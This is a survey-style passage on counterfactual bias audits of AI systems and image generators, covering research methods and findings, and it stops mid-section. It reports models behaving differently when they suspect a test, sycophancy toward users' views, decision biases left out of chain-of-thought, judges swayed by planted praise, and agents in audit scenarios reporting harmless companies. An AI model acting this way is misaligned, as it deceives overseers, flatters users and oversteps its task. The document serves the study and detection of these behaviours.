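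In Arabic, changing a person's gender in a test case often requires changing more than one word, because verbs, adjectives and pronouns must agree with it. If the auditor changes only "engineer" to its feminine form, one version is ungrammatical and the model may respond to the error. Alseelawi and Aljumaily therefore require authors to swap the whole agreeing phrase. They also require each question to be equally answerable for both groups. A question about the teachings of two religious communities fails this requirement if one community keeps its teachings private.

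They tried the checklist on their own first draft of 58 prompts in 25 groups. Alseelawi found at least one fault in 24 of the groups. Aljumaily independently reviewed the groups and accepted four, and their verdicts agreed on 19 of the 25. Three of the prompts named the quality being tested. An automated audit of the structure could not have found such faults. CAFFE and SCOPE contain thousands of times as many pairs, so reviewing them line by line is hardly possible.

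### Influences that a model does not mention

All these auditors decided in advance which groups to compare. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, let a language model propose the attributes as well. They looked for attributes that affect a system's decision but do not appear in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. An overseer who reads only that reasoning would miss such attributes.

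The pipeline starts from a set of real or synthetic cases, such as 2,500 loan applications. It groups similar cases, shows 30 of them to a language model and asks what might influence a decision. For each attribute the model proposes, it writes instructions for adding the attribute to an application and for removing it, then produces both versions. A second model discards attributes whose versions also differ in other ways, and it rejected 42 percent of the proposed attributes. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings 80 percent of the time, so some faulty pairs will have passed.

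The pipeline then compares decisions with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that flip and checks whether they flip equally often in both directions. In the earlier example of two hiring audits with 14 flips each, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would arise by chance about 1.3 percent of the time, while a split of 7 to 7 is no evidence of bias. Arcuschin and colleagues also tighten the significance threshold to allow for the number of attributes tested. Finally, they drop any attribute that appears as a reason in the system's output for more than 30 percent of the flipped cases.

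One study tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion, or about 92 additional approvals over 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed its decision. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other.

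A demographic audit would not have included some of the attributes. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones. QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to interview candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description listed no language requirement.

To test the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The pipeline detected 85 percent of the secret biases, always in the right direction, and correctly filtered out all the open ones. This shows that it can find strong planted biases, but natural biases of 2 to 5 points are harder to detect. The pipeline also can't find an attribute that the first model never proposes.

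The quality of the pairs varies with the attribute. Changing the name and pronouns leaves the rest of a résumé the same, but making an application formal means rewriting its sentences, which may also make it clearer or make the applicant sound better educated. Some combinations of attributes are improbable, such as an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

Every unmentioned gender bias favoured women, and every unmentioned racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. This held in all three tasks and across models from several companies, so chance effects of wording are unlikely to explain it. The systems may not show the same biases in ordinary use. Training against discrimination might have overcorrected, or the systems might have treated the cases as tests of fairness.

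### AI judges

Developers also use AI systems to grade the output of other AI systems, and an auditor can test such a judge by changing something that should not affect the grade. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) audits five multimodal models that grade edited images. Each judge receives the original image, the instruction and the edited image, and gives separate marks from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, the quality of the edit and preserving other details.

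The judges graded each of the test set's 1,196 edits with and without various irrelevant cues. Some cues are sentences in the prompt, such as a note that previous reviewers rated the edit very highly. Others alter the picture, such as a watermark, a black border or a small sticker away from the edited area. Huang and colleagues added these visual cues with fixed image operations instead of a generator, so they knew exactly which pixels had changed.

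They still had to show that the cues left the quality of the edit intact, since a sticker that covers a newly added hat would justify a lower score. They asked other multimodal models whether each cue had changed the edit, and tested these verifiers on harmless changes, made by saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG, and on harmful ones, made by blurring the edited area or restoring it to its original state. When they reversed the edit completely, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected the change in 88 of 93 cases and GPT-4o mini in 3. A pass from GPT-4o mini is therefore almost no evidence that the requested edit survived. Gemini was a much better verifier, but it was also one of the five judges being audited.

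Annotators checked 30 pictures for each visual cue. The only doubtful cue was a magnified copy of the edited area in a corner of the picture. Annotators said this cue changed the edit in 2 pictures and changed it slightly in 9 more, so Huang and colleagues left it out of their totals. A cue with no failures among 30 pictures could still have a true failure rate as high as about 10 percent.

The judges' scores varied a lot at random. When the prompt named the model that had made the edit, Gemini's score for following the instruction changed by 1.78 points on average, up or down. But saving the picture again changed the score by about 1.75 points, and asking the same question twice changed it by about 1.4, so the 1.78-point change is not evidence of a strong bias. CAFFE reports failure rates without this kind of comparison.

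Several biases were clearly larger than the noise. Invented praise attributed to earlier reviewers raised all three marks from all five judges, by 0.2 to 0.7 points on average. This is the cleanest result because the picture did not change. When the judges chose the better of two edits, swapping the order of the edits reversed 60.9 percent of Qwen3.5's choices, compared with 10.5 percent when the researchers repeated the question unchanged.

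The sticker's effect is harder to interpret. It lowered the marks for preserving details by 0.45 to 1.71 points, but a person might also mark down a picture with a stray sticker on it. The human check covered only whether the requested edit was intact, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot separate bias from a legitimate penalty. The sticker also lowered the marks for following the instruction by 0.63 to 1.04 points, which is better evidence of bias because a sticker elsewhere in the picture does not affect whether the editor followed the instruction.

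These findings also matter to auditors who use multimodal models to verify their own counterfactual pairs, because a model may accept a pair when the two pictures are shown in one order and reject it when they are swapped.

### Scenarios written by models

Language models can write new test situations as well as variants of an existing text. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) used models to write 154 sets of questions about behaviours such as a desire for power or a reluctance to be shut down. Human raters found the questions relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels.

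One of their tests is close to a counterfactual pair. A model wrote short biographies in which users describe themselves, some with liberal and some with conservative views, and each biography preceded the same kind of political question. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would presumably like, a tendency known as sycophancy. The biographies are compound treatments because they mention much besides politics, including where the person lives and what they enjoy. The result therefore shows a response to a type of person, and the test cannot separate the effect of the stated opinion from the effect of the other details.

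Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since released two tools that automate more of the process. In Petri (October 2025), the auditor writes a short instruction in plain language, and an AI agent plays the users and simulates the tools in a long conversation with the target system. A judge model then scores the transcript. In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. In some scenarios, the target system could discover wrongdoing at a fictional company and report it. Models sometimes reported the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Comparing harmful and harmless versions of one story is a counterfactual test, and the results suggest that the models reacted partly to how closely the story resembled a scandal.

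Bloom (December 2025) takes a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios that might elicit it, runs them and reports how often the behaviour appears. Anthropic compared several judge models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts, and the best judge model had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

Neither tool produces controlled pairs by default. The simulated user responds to the target system's replies, so two conversations whose opening messages differ by one word can soon be about different things. To attribute a difference between the conversations to that word, an auditor has to either fix the later messages in advance, which makes the conversation less natural, or run each version many times and compare averages.

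### When the system recognises a test

A model trained on text about audits may recognize a test case as a test, such as a résumé with a conspicuous name or a set of company files with obvious evidence of crimes in the first folder. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

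A system that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently during one. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), about 13 percent of the transcripts from automated audits included statements by the model that it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that they associated with recognising artificial situations, its misbehaviour increased in some of the experiments. Suppressing these patterns may have other effects, but the result suggests that recognition had been improving the model's conduct.

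If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the effect on a counterfactual audit depends on whether it recognises both versions of a pair equally often. Suppose a lender's system approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women in real use, but 60 percent of both when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of the test cases for each sex, the audit will measure a gap of 2 percentage points instead of 10.

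Suppose the system treats men and women alike, but its approval rate rises by 10 percentage points when it identifies a prompt as a test. If it recognises 70 percent of the women's versions as tests and 30 percent of the men's, this confound will make women appear to have an advantage of 4 percentage points. Prompts that state a minority identity for no apparent reason seem likely to cause such a difference in recognition, though none of these studies measured it.

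A hiring experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) fits the first example. With simple prompts, instructions against discrimination kept the models' decisions nearly equal across racial and gender groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared between groups. One possible explanation is that the models recognized the simple prompts as tests. Another is that the stricter hiring standard exposed a bias that an easier one had hidden.

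Counting how often a system mentions a test is a poor way to tell whether it suspects one. Arcuschin and colleagues found many influences that models did not mention, and suspicion of a test could be another. Fewer hints in the prompt should help, which is one reason Qistas has a rule against naming the quality under test. Aljumaily objected that naming two groups side by side is already a hint. If so, asking which of two people from different provinces was late reveals the test, and showing each person in a separate query would be safer.

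### Preference for familiar text

A generator also leaves its own style in its text, and the target system may favour that style. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge summaries of news articles. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those of other models and people more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' preference for their own summaries grew with their ability to recognise them.

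However, a model may favour its own text without recognising it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that models gave higher scores than people did to text that was predictable to the model, whether or not the model had written it. If predictability explains the bias, a model would also favour text by a related model, because similar wording is predictable to both.

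The effect also appears in résumé screening. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the model that screened them were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

An auditor can easily mistake this preference for a demographic bias. Suppose the auditor has a model rewrite women's cover letters as men's. If the screening system adds 4 points out of 100 for the model's style and nothing for gender, the men's letters will score 4 points higher. As with edited photographs, rewriting both versions helps less if one needs more rewriting, such as an informal loan application that the generator has to make formal.

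Using a generator from another company helps only in part, because developers train on overlapping text and sometimes on each other's outputs. In CAFFE, GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts and was also one of the three target systems. It had the lowest overall failure rate, which may be because it is a more stable model or because the prompts were in its own words. A second set of prompts from an unrelated generator would help to separate these explanations.

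## How often generators change more than they were asked to

Auditors often discover unintended changes by accident, as with the earrings on StyleGAN2's faces. Two studies from 2026 set out to count them. One measured changes in a person's skin tone and apparent race when an editor altered something else. The other checked thousands of edited faces against a list of twenty attributes.

### Skin tone and race in edited portraits

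Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested three editors whose weights anyone can download: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They chose 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied the same 20 instructions to every portrait, producing 5,040 edited pictures.

Half of the instructions assigned an occupation, such as company executive, politician or cleaner. The others described a circumstance, such as using a wheelchair, receiving free meals or being thirty years older. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender, so any change in these was unrequested.

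Two vision-language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each edited picture with its original and gave scores from 1 to 5. On the skin-tone scale, 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin. By this measure, the image editors lightened the skin in 62 to 71 percent of their pictures. The share was 72 to 75 percent for pictures of Indian and Black people, 54 percent for East Asian people and 44 percent for White people.

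For race, a score of 1 means no change and 5 a complete change. Seo and colleagues counted any score of 3 ("ambiguous") or more as a race change:

| Person in the source portrait | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
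| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Averaged over the three editors, the rate is 14 percent for Indian people and 1 percent for White people. The averages for Latino, Middle Eastern, Black and Southeast Asian people are close to the Indian average, all between 12 and 14 percent, and the order of the groups differs between editors. Each figure is based on only twelve portraits, each edited twenty times.

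The pattern would fit a general tendency to make faces look more White, which would leave White people's apparent race unchanged. Seo and colleagues suggest this explanation but stress that their experiment cannot identify the cause.

Such drift could hide a bias. Suppose an auditor takes photographs of Black and White people, uses an image editor to dress them all as doctors, and compares the salaries a model recommends for each group. If some of the Black doctors now look White, the audit will underestimate any racial gap.

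### How much lightening people saw

Thirty people recruited online rated 1,000 of the pictures, with three people rating each one. For the 500 pictures that came from the main experiment, the models' skin-tone scores averaged between 3.46 and 3.64, depending on the editor, while the human scores averaged between 3.18 and 3.22. Relative to the neutral score of 3, the human scores showed about a third as much lightening as the models' scores.

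The human scores still differed significantly between racial groups (p < 0.001), which supports the finding that lightening is uneven. But Seo and colleagues report the human scores only as averages, so there is no human figure to compare with the 62 to 71 percent.

The way the two models' scores were combined may explain part of the difference. Scores at most one point apart were averaged, with halves rounded up. If one model gave a picture a 3 (no change) and the other gave it a 4 (slight lightening), the picture counted as lightened. If the scores were 2 (slight darkening) and 3, it counted as unchanged. For race, the same rule counted a 2 and a 3 as a race change. The rating prompt also stated the person's race, which could have influenced the scores.

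Lighting is another possible explanation. A portrait of a politician addressing the public may be more brightly lit than the original snapshot, and skin looks lighter in bright light. Seo and colleagues recommend that future studies measure the colours directly.

Human and model scores were closer for race change, with human averages of 1.39 to 1.52 and model averages of 1.36 to 1.62. But the models' average scores for how well the editors followed the instruction were 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than the human ones. By the models' scores, Step1X-Edit ignored or barely carried out the instruction in 21.6 percent of its pictures, FLUX.2-dev in 6.2 percent and Qwen-Image-Edit in 3.0 percent. The true failure rates are probably higher, since the models gave higher scores than people did.

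In a separate test with 50 sentences about occupations, 84 percent of FLUX.2-dev's pictures and 86 percent of Qwen-Image-Edit's matched the gender stereotype for the job. This is weak evidence of unrequested changes, because most of the sentences contain a pronoun that indicates the person's gender. For example, in one sentence a carpenter meets a teacher "so that he could fix the cabinets", so an editor that draws a male carpenter has followed the prompt.

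### Describing the person in the prompt

Unlike Chen and colleagues' prompt for FOCUS, none of the 20 instructions listed features to preserve. Seo and colleagues tested whether such a list would help. They had Gemini describe the skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features in each source portrait, without naming a race. They then repeated 500 of the edits with the description placed before the instruction, for example telling the editor to maintain the person's "deep brown skin with warm undertones".

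Seo and colleagues report that the descriptions lowered FLUX.2-dev's average race-change score by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. These figures cannot be averages over all the pictures. The average score without the descriptions was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62, but the reductions for the seven groups average 0.87. The figures might cover only the pictures in which race had changed, though they do not say so. Human raters also saw less unintended change with the descriptions, so the improvement is credible, but its size is uncertain.

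The descriptions also made the editors less likely to do what the instruction asked, lowering the average score for carrying out the edit by 0.43 points. An auditor would therefore see fewer unrequested changes but more failures to make the requested one, which are easier to notice and discard. This would be a problem if the weaker edits were concentrated in one group, because the auditor would then be comparing strongly edited pictures of one group with weakly edited pictures of another.

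### Checking edited faces against a list

To build CounterFace, their collection of face pairs, Ramesh and colleagues instead let the generators make mistakes, then used AI models to find the pairs that met all three requirements.

Ramesh and colleagues generated 900 source faces for each of eight groups, men and women of four ethnicities. They edited every face in 20 ways, for example by adding glasses, a goatee or a smile, or removing the feature if it was already there, which gave 144,000 candidate pairs. InstructPix2Pix and two similar editors had failed in early trials, often turning the face into a different person, so they used two older methods, SEGA for diffusion models and StyleCLIP for GANs. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the newest editors.

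One set of verifiers checked for artefacts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro then labelled which of the 20 attributes each face had. Of the 26,733 pairs that were valid and correct, 11,821 (44 percent) were also specific. In the other 56 percent, the verifiers detected a change in at least one other attribute.

The pass rates varied widely by edit and by group. The averages in this table give each of the eight groups equal weight.

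| Edit | Average pass rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 86% | Indian women, 51% | Black men and White men, 100% |
| Blond hair | 81% | Indian men, 47% | Indian women, 100% |
| Smile | 77% | White women, 53% | Indian men, 94% |
| Face mask | 65% | Indian men, 6% | Indian women, 100% |
| Heavy make-up | 38% | White women, 23% | East Asian women, 54% |
| Shoulder-length hair | 33% | Black women, 15% | Indian men, 64% |
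| Goatee | 32% | White women, 13% | East Asian men, 56% |
| Pigtails | 27% | Black men, 10% | East Asian women, 58% |

Averaged over all 20 edits, White women had the lowest pass rate, at 46 percent, and Indian women the highest, at 67 percent. In the portrait study, by contrast, White people's faces changed least. The gap between Indian men and Indian women for face masks is so large that it probably comes from a single recurring side effect or a recurring mistake by a verifier.

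Ramesh and colleagues describe the pass rate as the share of generated pairs that pass every check, but the rate seems to exclude pairs that had already failed on validity or correctness. For glasses on East Asian men, they could not find 75 good pairs among up to 900 candidates, yet the pass rate is 87 percent. The numbers of pairs implied by the pass rates also add up to about 26,900, close to the number of valid and correct pairs. The table therefore mostly shows how often an otherwise successful edit changed something else.

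### The effect of stopping at 75 pairs

Ramesh and colleagues wanted 75 good pairs for each of the 160 combinations of edit and group, and reached that number for 153 of them. They stopped checking a combination once it had 75, which left many candidates unchecked, so dividing 11,821 by 144,000 would not give a success rate.

The stopping rule also distorts the 44 percent figure, because combinations with a smaller share of specific pairs contribute more pairs to the total of 26,733. For blond hair on Indian women, the first 75 valid and correct pairs were all specific, so this combination contributes 75 pairs. For goatees on White women, it took about 568 pairs to find 75 specific ones, so this combination counts more than seven times as much.

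If every combination counts equally, the average pass rate is 58 percent, and the share with an unrequested change falls from 56 to 42 percent. An auditor should not expect either of these shares, because an audit that only adds glasses would have a much higher pass rate than one that gives men pigtails.

### What the verifiers missed

The specificity check had some sensible exceptions. The verifiers ignored changes to a smile or lipstick under a face mask, because the mask hides the mouth. They also ignored changes in skin tone unless it was the target attribute, because edits such as heavy make-up can alter it slightly. A pair in which the editor added glasses and lightened the skin could therefore pass, even though lightening was the most common unintended change in the portrait study. The check did not cover age, face shape or lighting.

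The verifiers could also reject good pairs. On small sets of test faces, they judged each attribute correctly about 98 percent of the time. But a pair has to pass on about seventeen other attributes. If a verifier misjudges each of them in 2 percent of pairs, and the errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or 29 percent, of perfect pairs. Checking more attributes catches more unintended changes but also rejects more good pairs.

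To check the verifiers, Ramesh and colleagues had 900 people judge 1,583 pairs, about half of which the verifiers had accepted. On average, three people saw each pair and answered the same yes-or-no questions about each face. Ramesh and colleagues then applied the three requirements to each person's answers.

| Verifiers' decision | At least one person agreed | A majority agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 84.08% | 62.63% |
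| Rejected | 88.00% | 74.00% |

The paper's headline figure of 84 percent uses the lenient criterion, under which a pair can count as good even if two of three people found a fault. By majority vote, 37 percent of the pairs the verifiers accepted did not meet the requirements, though some of those may have been fine, because people can make mistakes when they answer so many questions. The verifiers were still useful, since 63 percent of the pairs they accepted were good by majority vote, compared with 26 percent of those they rejected.

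Identity was less of a problem. In 95 percent of the pairs, a majority thought that both faces showed the same person.

### An audit with and without the specificity check

Ramesh and colleagues also tested whether unintended changes affect an audit's results. They used the pairs to audit six face recognition systems and measured how often each system failed to recognise the two pictures as the same person. They then repeated the audit with pairs that had passed the validity and correctness checks but not necessarily the specificity check. The table shows some of the error rates for Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial system.

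| Edit and group | With the specificity check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thick beard, Black women | 28% | 92% |
| Thick beard, White men | 3% | 28% |
| Face mask, Black women | 8% | 36% |
| Sunglasses, Indian women | 3% | 25% |
| Shoulder-length hair, Black men | 5% | 32% |
| Shoulder-length hair, White men | 0% | 7% |
| Smile, Black women | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who skipped the specificity check would also overstate the racial gap in Rekognition's errors for men with shoulder-length hair. The error rate is 5 percentage points higher for Black men than for White men when the pairs have passed the check, and 25 points higher when they have not.

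Error rates rose for most combinations in all six systems, though a few fell. This is direct evidence that the choice of pairs can change an audit's result, but the unintended changes may not account for the whole increase. The verifiers recorded whether a beard was present, not how thick it was. Fuller beards probably come with other changes more often, so the specificity check may have removed the strongest edits as well as the least specific ones.

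In face recognition, almost any unintended change makes two pictures less alike, so such changes mostly raise the error rate. In a salary audit, they could widen or narrow the gap.

### Realism that differs by race

A generator can also produce more convincing faces for some groups than for others. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which 315 people tried to tell real faces from faces generated by StyleGAN2. They were right 48.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and were least accurate on White faces.

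*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Sutherland and colleagues, 2023) combined a reanalysis of earlier data with a new experiment on 124 adults. People judged AI-generated White faces to be human more often than photographs of real White people. The effect did not extend to other groups, and Live Science's *AI faces are 'more real' than human faces* reports that generated faces of people of colour still looked slightly wrong to viewers. Miller and colleagues point to the disproportionate number of White faces in the training data as an explanation. The University of Aberdeen's press release about the study, *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*, also warned of AI tools that gave people of colour the skin and eye colour of White people, much as the portrait editors did later.

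The result has not always held for newer generators. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people 20 real faces and 20 made by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. The faces came from four ethnic groups. People judged 74 percent of the real faces to be real, but 43 percent of the generated ones. Ivory and colleagues note that the earlier studies used GANs, which may explain the difference. Their participants also saw labelled examples before they started.

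Sulimani and colleagues ran their own test with 54 people, using only White faces, and about 65 percent of the answers were correct. Ivory and colleagues report only combined results for all four groups, so neither study shows whether the racial difference persists in newer generators.

If realism varies with race, it confounds any audit of race. Suppose a model treats all races alike but recommends $4,000 less for a person whose picture looks artificial. If 40 percent of the Black faces and 15 percent of the White faces look artificial, the audit will show an average gap of $1,000 in favour of White people. Using only generated faces does not remove this gap, because their realism still differs by race.

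Removing unconvincing faces may help, but it would remove more Black faces than White ones, and those that remain may be unusual in other ways. The target system may also respond to traces of generation that people cannot see, so equal realism ratings do not prove that the groups are equally realistic to the system.

Generated faces can also differ from real ones in attractiveness. In the test by Sulimani and colleagues, each generated face matched a real one in age range, colouring and facial structure, but people rated the generated faces as more attractive, at 4.58 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale. An auditor who compares a real photograph of one group with a generated picture of another may therefore be measuring a response to attractiveness.

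### Why there is no single rate

The available measurements range from 1 percent to 71 percent, largely because they count different things.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62–71% | Skin looks lighter | Portraits edited to show an occupation or circumstance (Seo and colleagues) | Two vision-language models |
| 14% and 1% | Race looks ambiguous or different | The same edits, for Indian and for White people | Two vision-language models |
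| 3–22% | The requested change is missing or barely visible | The same edits, for all groups | Two vision-language models |
| 56% | Another attribute on the list changed | Valid and correct pairs, with too many from difficult combinations (Ramesh and colleagues) | Vision-language models |
| 37% | The pair does not meet the requirements | Pairs that the verifiers had accepted | A majority of about three people |
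| 12% | The expression differs from the usual one for that photograph | Faces edited for race and gender (Chen and colleagues) | A vision-language model |

An auditor cannot average these figures or use them to rank the generators, because checking more attributes or using a stricter judge reveals more changes. The requested edit also matters, since an instruction to turn someone into a politician gives an editor more freedom than an instruction to add glasses.

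Whether an unintended change confounds an audit depends on which versions the auditor compares and how the target system responds, so even a perfect count of unintended changes would not give the number of confounds. When Ramesh and colleagues dropped the specificity check for edits that darken White men's skin, the error rate of FaceNet, an older open-source system, rose from 54 to 69 percent, while Rekognition's stayed at zero.

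## Placebo edits and statistical corrections

An auditor can use a placebo edit to measure how strongly the target system responds to editing in general. A placebo edit changes the input about as much as the real edit but leaves the target attribute alone. If the system responds just as strongly to the placebo, the audit provides no evidence that the attribute matters more than any other change.

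Yang and colleagues made this comparison on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They kept only questions in which the patient's gender has no clinical relevance. In one version of each question, they swapped words such as "he" and "male" for their opposites. In another, they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1 percent after the rewording. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.27), although the first figure alone would suggest serious gender bias.

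A 70-billion-parameter version did change more of its answers after the gender swap (7.4 percent) than after the paraphrase (6.0 percent, p = 0.04). The difference of 1.4 percentage points is about a fifth of the raw flip rate for the gender swap.

### Matching the size of the edit

A paraphrase is a fair placebo only if it is about as large as the real edit. When Yang and colleagues had a language model reword medical descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B flipped its answer to one question in 6 percent of cases when 5 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) changed, and in 14 percent when 60 percent changed. Using a heavy paraphrase as the placebo for a one-word edit would therefore hide the edit's effect, and using a light one for a long rewrite would make the rewrite look important whatever its content.

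For each text, they calculated the share of tokens that the real edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a placebo paraphrase that changed the same share. A program measured each paraphrase and requested another, up to 50 times, until the two shares were within half a percentage point of each other. If no attempt came that close, they used the nearest one that did not exceed the target. In one message, a 28-year-old describes a "somewhat intense ache" after sneezing. The gender swap changes one of the message's 58 tokens, and the placebo changes "somewhat" to "fairly".

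The matching worked for 196 of the 200 gender edits to these descriptions. It mostly failed for edits that changed more than 20 percent of the tokens, such as those that added exclamations and expressive language. Only 43 of the 196 placebos for these larger edits reached the required size, and the others fell short by 27 points on average.

### Three tests on one example

Suppose a model reads descriptions of four male patients and gives the probability that each should visit a clinic. A probability above 50 percent counts as a "yes." The auditor rewrites the descriptions so that the patients are women, and separately paraphrases the originals. All the probabilities are invented.

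| Patient | Original | Changed to a woman | Paraphrased | Divergence, gender | Divergence, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 45% | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| 3 | 35% | 25% | 45% | 0.0086 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0.0097 | 0.0097 |
| **Average** | **60%** | **50%** | **60%** | **0.0084** | **0.0085** |

The last two columns contain the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after an edit, and M is their average, then

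JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)]

and the sum runs over the possible answers k. For the first patient's gender edit, P is 70 percent yes and 30 percent no, Q is 60 and 40, and M is 65 and 35. The two KL terms are 0.0081 and 0.0078, and their average is 0.0079.

For each patient, Yang and colleagues subtract the paraphrase divergence from the gender divergence, then use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. In the example it is slightly below zero, so gender shows no effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

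The test for flip rates is a bootstrap. A program draws patients at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeping each patient's two results together, and recalculates both flip rates. It does this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of samples in which the gender edit flips no more answers than the paraphrase does. In this example, both edits flip only the second patient's answer, so the two rates are equal in every sample and p is 1.

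Neither test uses the direction of the changes, and in the example that is where the bias lies. The gender edit lowers the probability for every patient, while the paraphrase raises it for two and lowers it for two. A regression can detect this:

output after the gender edit − output after the paraphrase = β × d + error,

where d is +1 for a change to a woman and −1 for a change to a man. All four patients have d = +1, so β is the average difference, −10 percentage points. With 100 patients in the same pattern, β would be about ten standard errors from zero, and the other two tests would still find nothing. If the auditor also turns some women into men, a shift that every gender swap causes in either direction cancels out of β.

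### Five datasets

Yang and colleagues applied these tests to MedQA and four other datasets. MedPerturb contains descriptions of patients, Q-Pain covers decisions about pain medication, DiscrimEval covers yes-or-no decisions about people, and Bias-in-Bios contains professional biographies.

| Dataset | Cases | Result compared with the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Pain | 50 | Paraphrases also had significant effects in 4 of the 5 significant group comparisons |
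| DiscrimEval | 70 | None of 14 demographic contrasts significant |
| MedPerturb | 100 | 5 of 120 tests significant, none for gender |
| MedQA | 919 | Small excess effect of gender in one of two models |
| Bias-in-Bios | 4,472 | Clear effect of gender, about −0.5 log-odds |

MedPerturb reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models, as the original study had. The models judged whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges such as "maybe", or made the language more colourful. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change made 120 tests, so Yang and colleagues tightened the significance threshold.

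All five significant results came from colourful language in the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with that edit than with the paraphrase. Some of the colourful edits were larger than their placebos, which may account for part of the excess, although half of the placebos reached at least 97 percent of the target size. The placebos for the hedges were often too small, which would tend to inflate the hedges' excess effect, but that effect was still not significant.

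In DiscrimEval, the reference person is a white man aged 60, and each contrast changes his gender, race or age. Describing him as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a "yes" (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") by 1.00 on average. This would raise an undecided model's probability of "yes" from 50 to 73 percent. An earlier audit had found a similar pattern in Claude 2.0, but here none of the 14 contrasts had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase of the same size.

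On Bias-in-Bios, two Qwen3 models classified each biography as a professor's or a nurse's. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 relative to a paraphrase. That would lower an undecided model's probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 percent. But the models were nearly certain about most biographies, so the larger one changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. An auditor who looked only at how often answers changed might have called it unbiased.

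The Q-Pain result is harder to interpret. Q-Pain had found that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, would deny pain treatment to Asian men more often than to some other groups. In the new analysis, five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, and in four of them the matching paraphrase also changed the probability of denial significantly. The demographic effect could still have been larger than the paraphrase effect, or gone in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues also ran regressions that compare race directly with the paraphrase and found no effect, but these compared only Black with white men and Asian with white men, and neither pair was among the five significant comparisons.

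### Checking the placebo test

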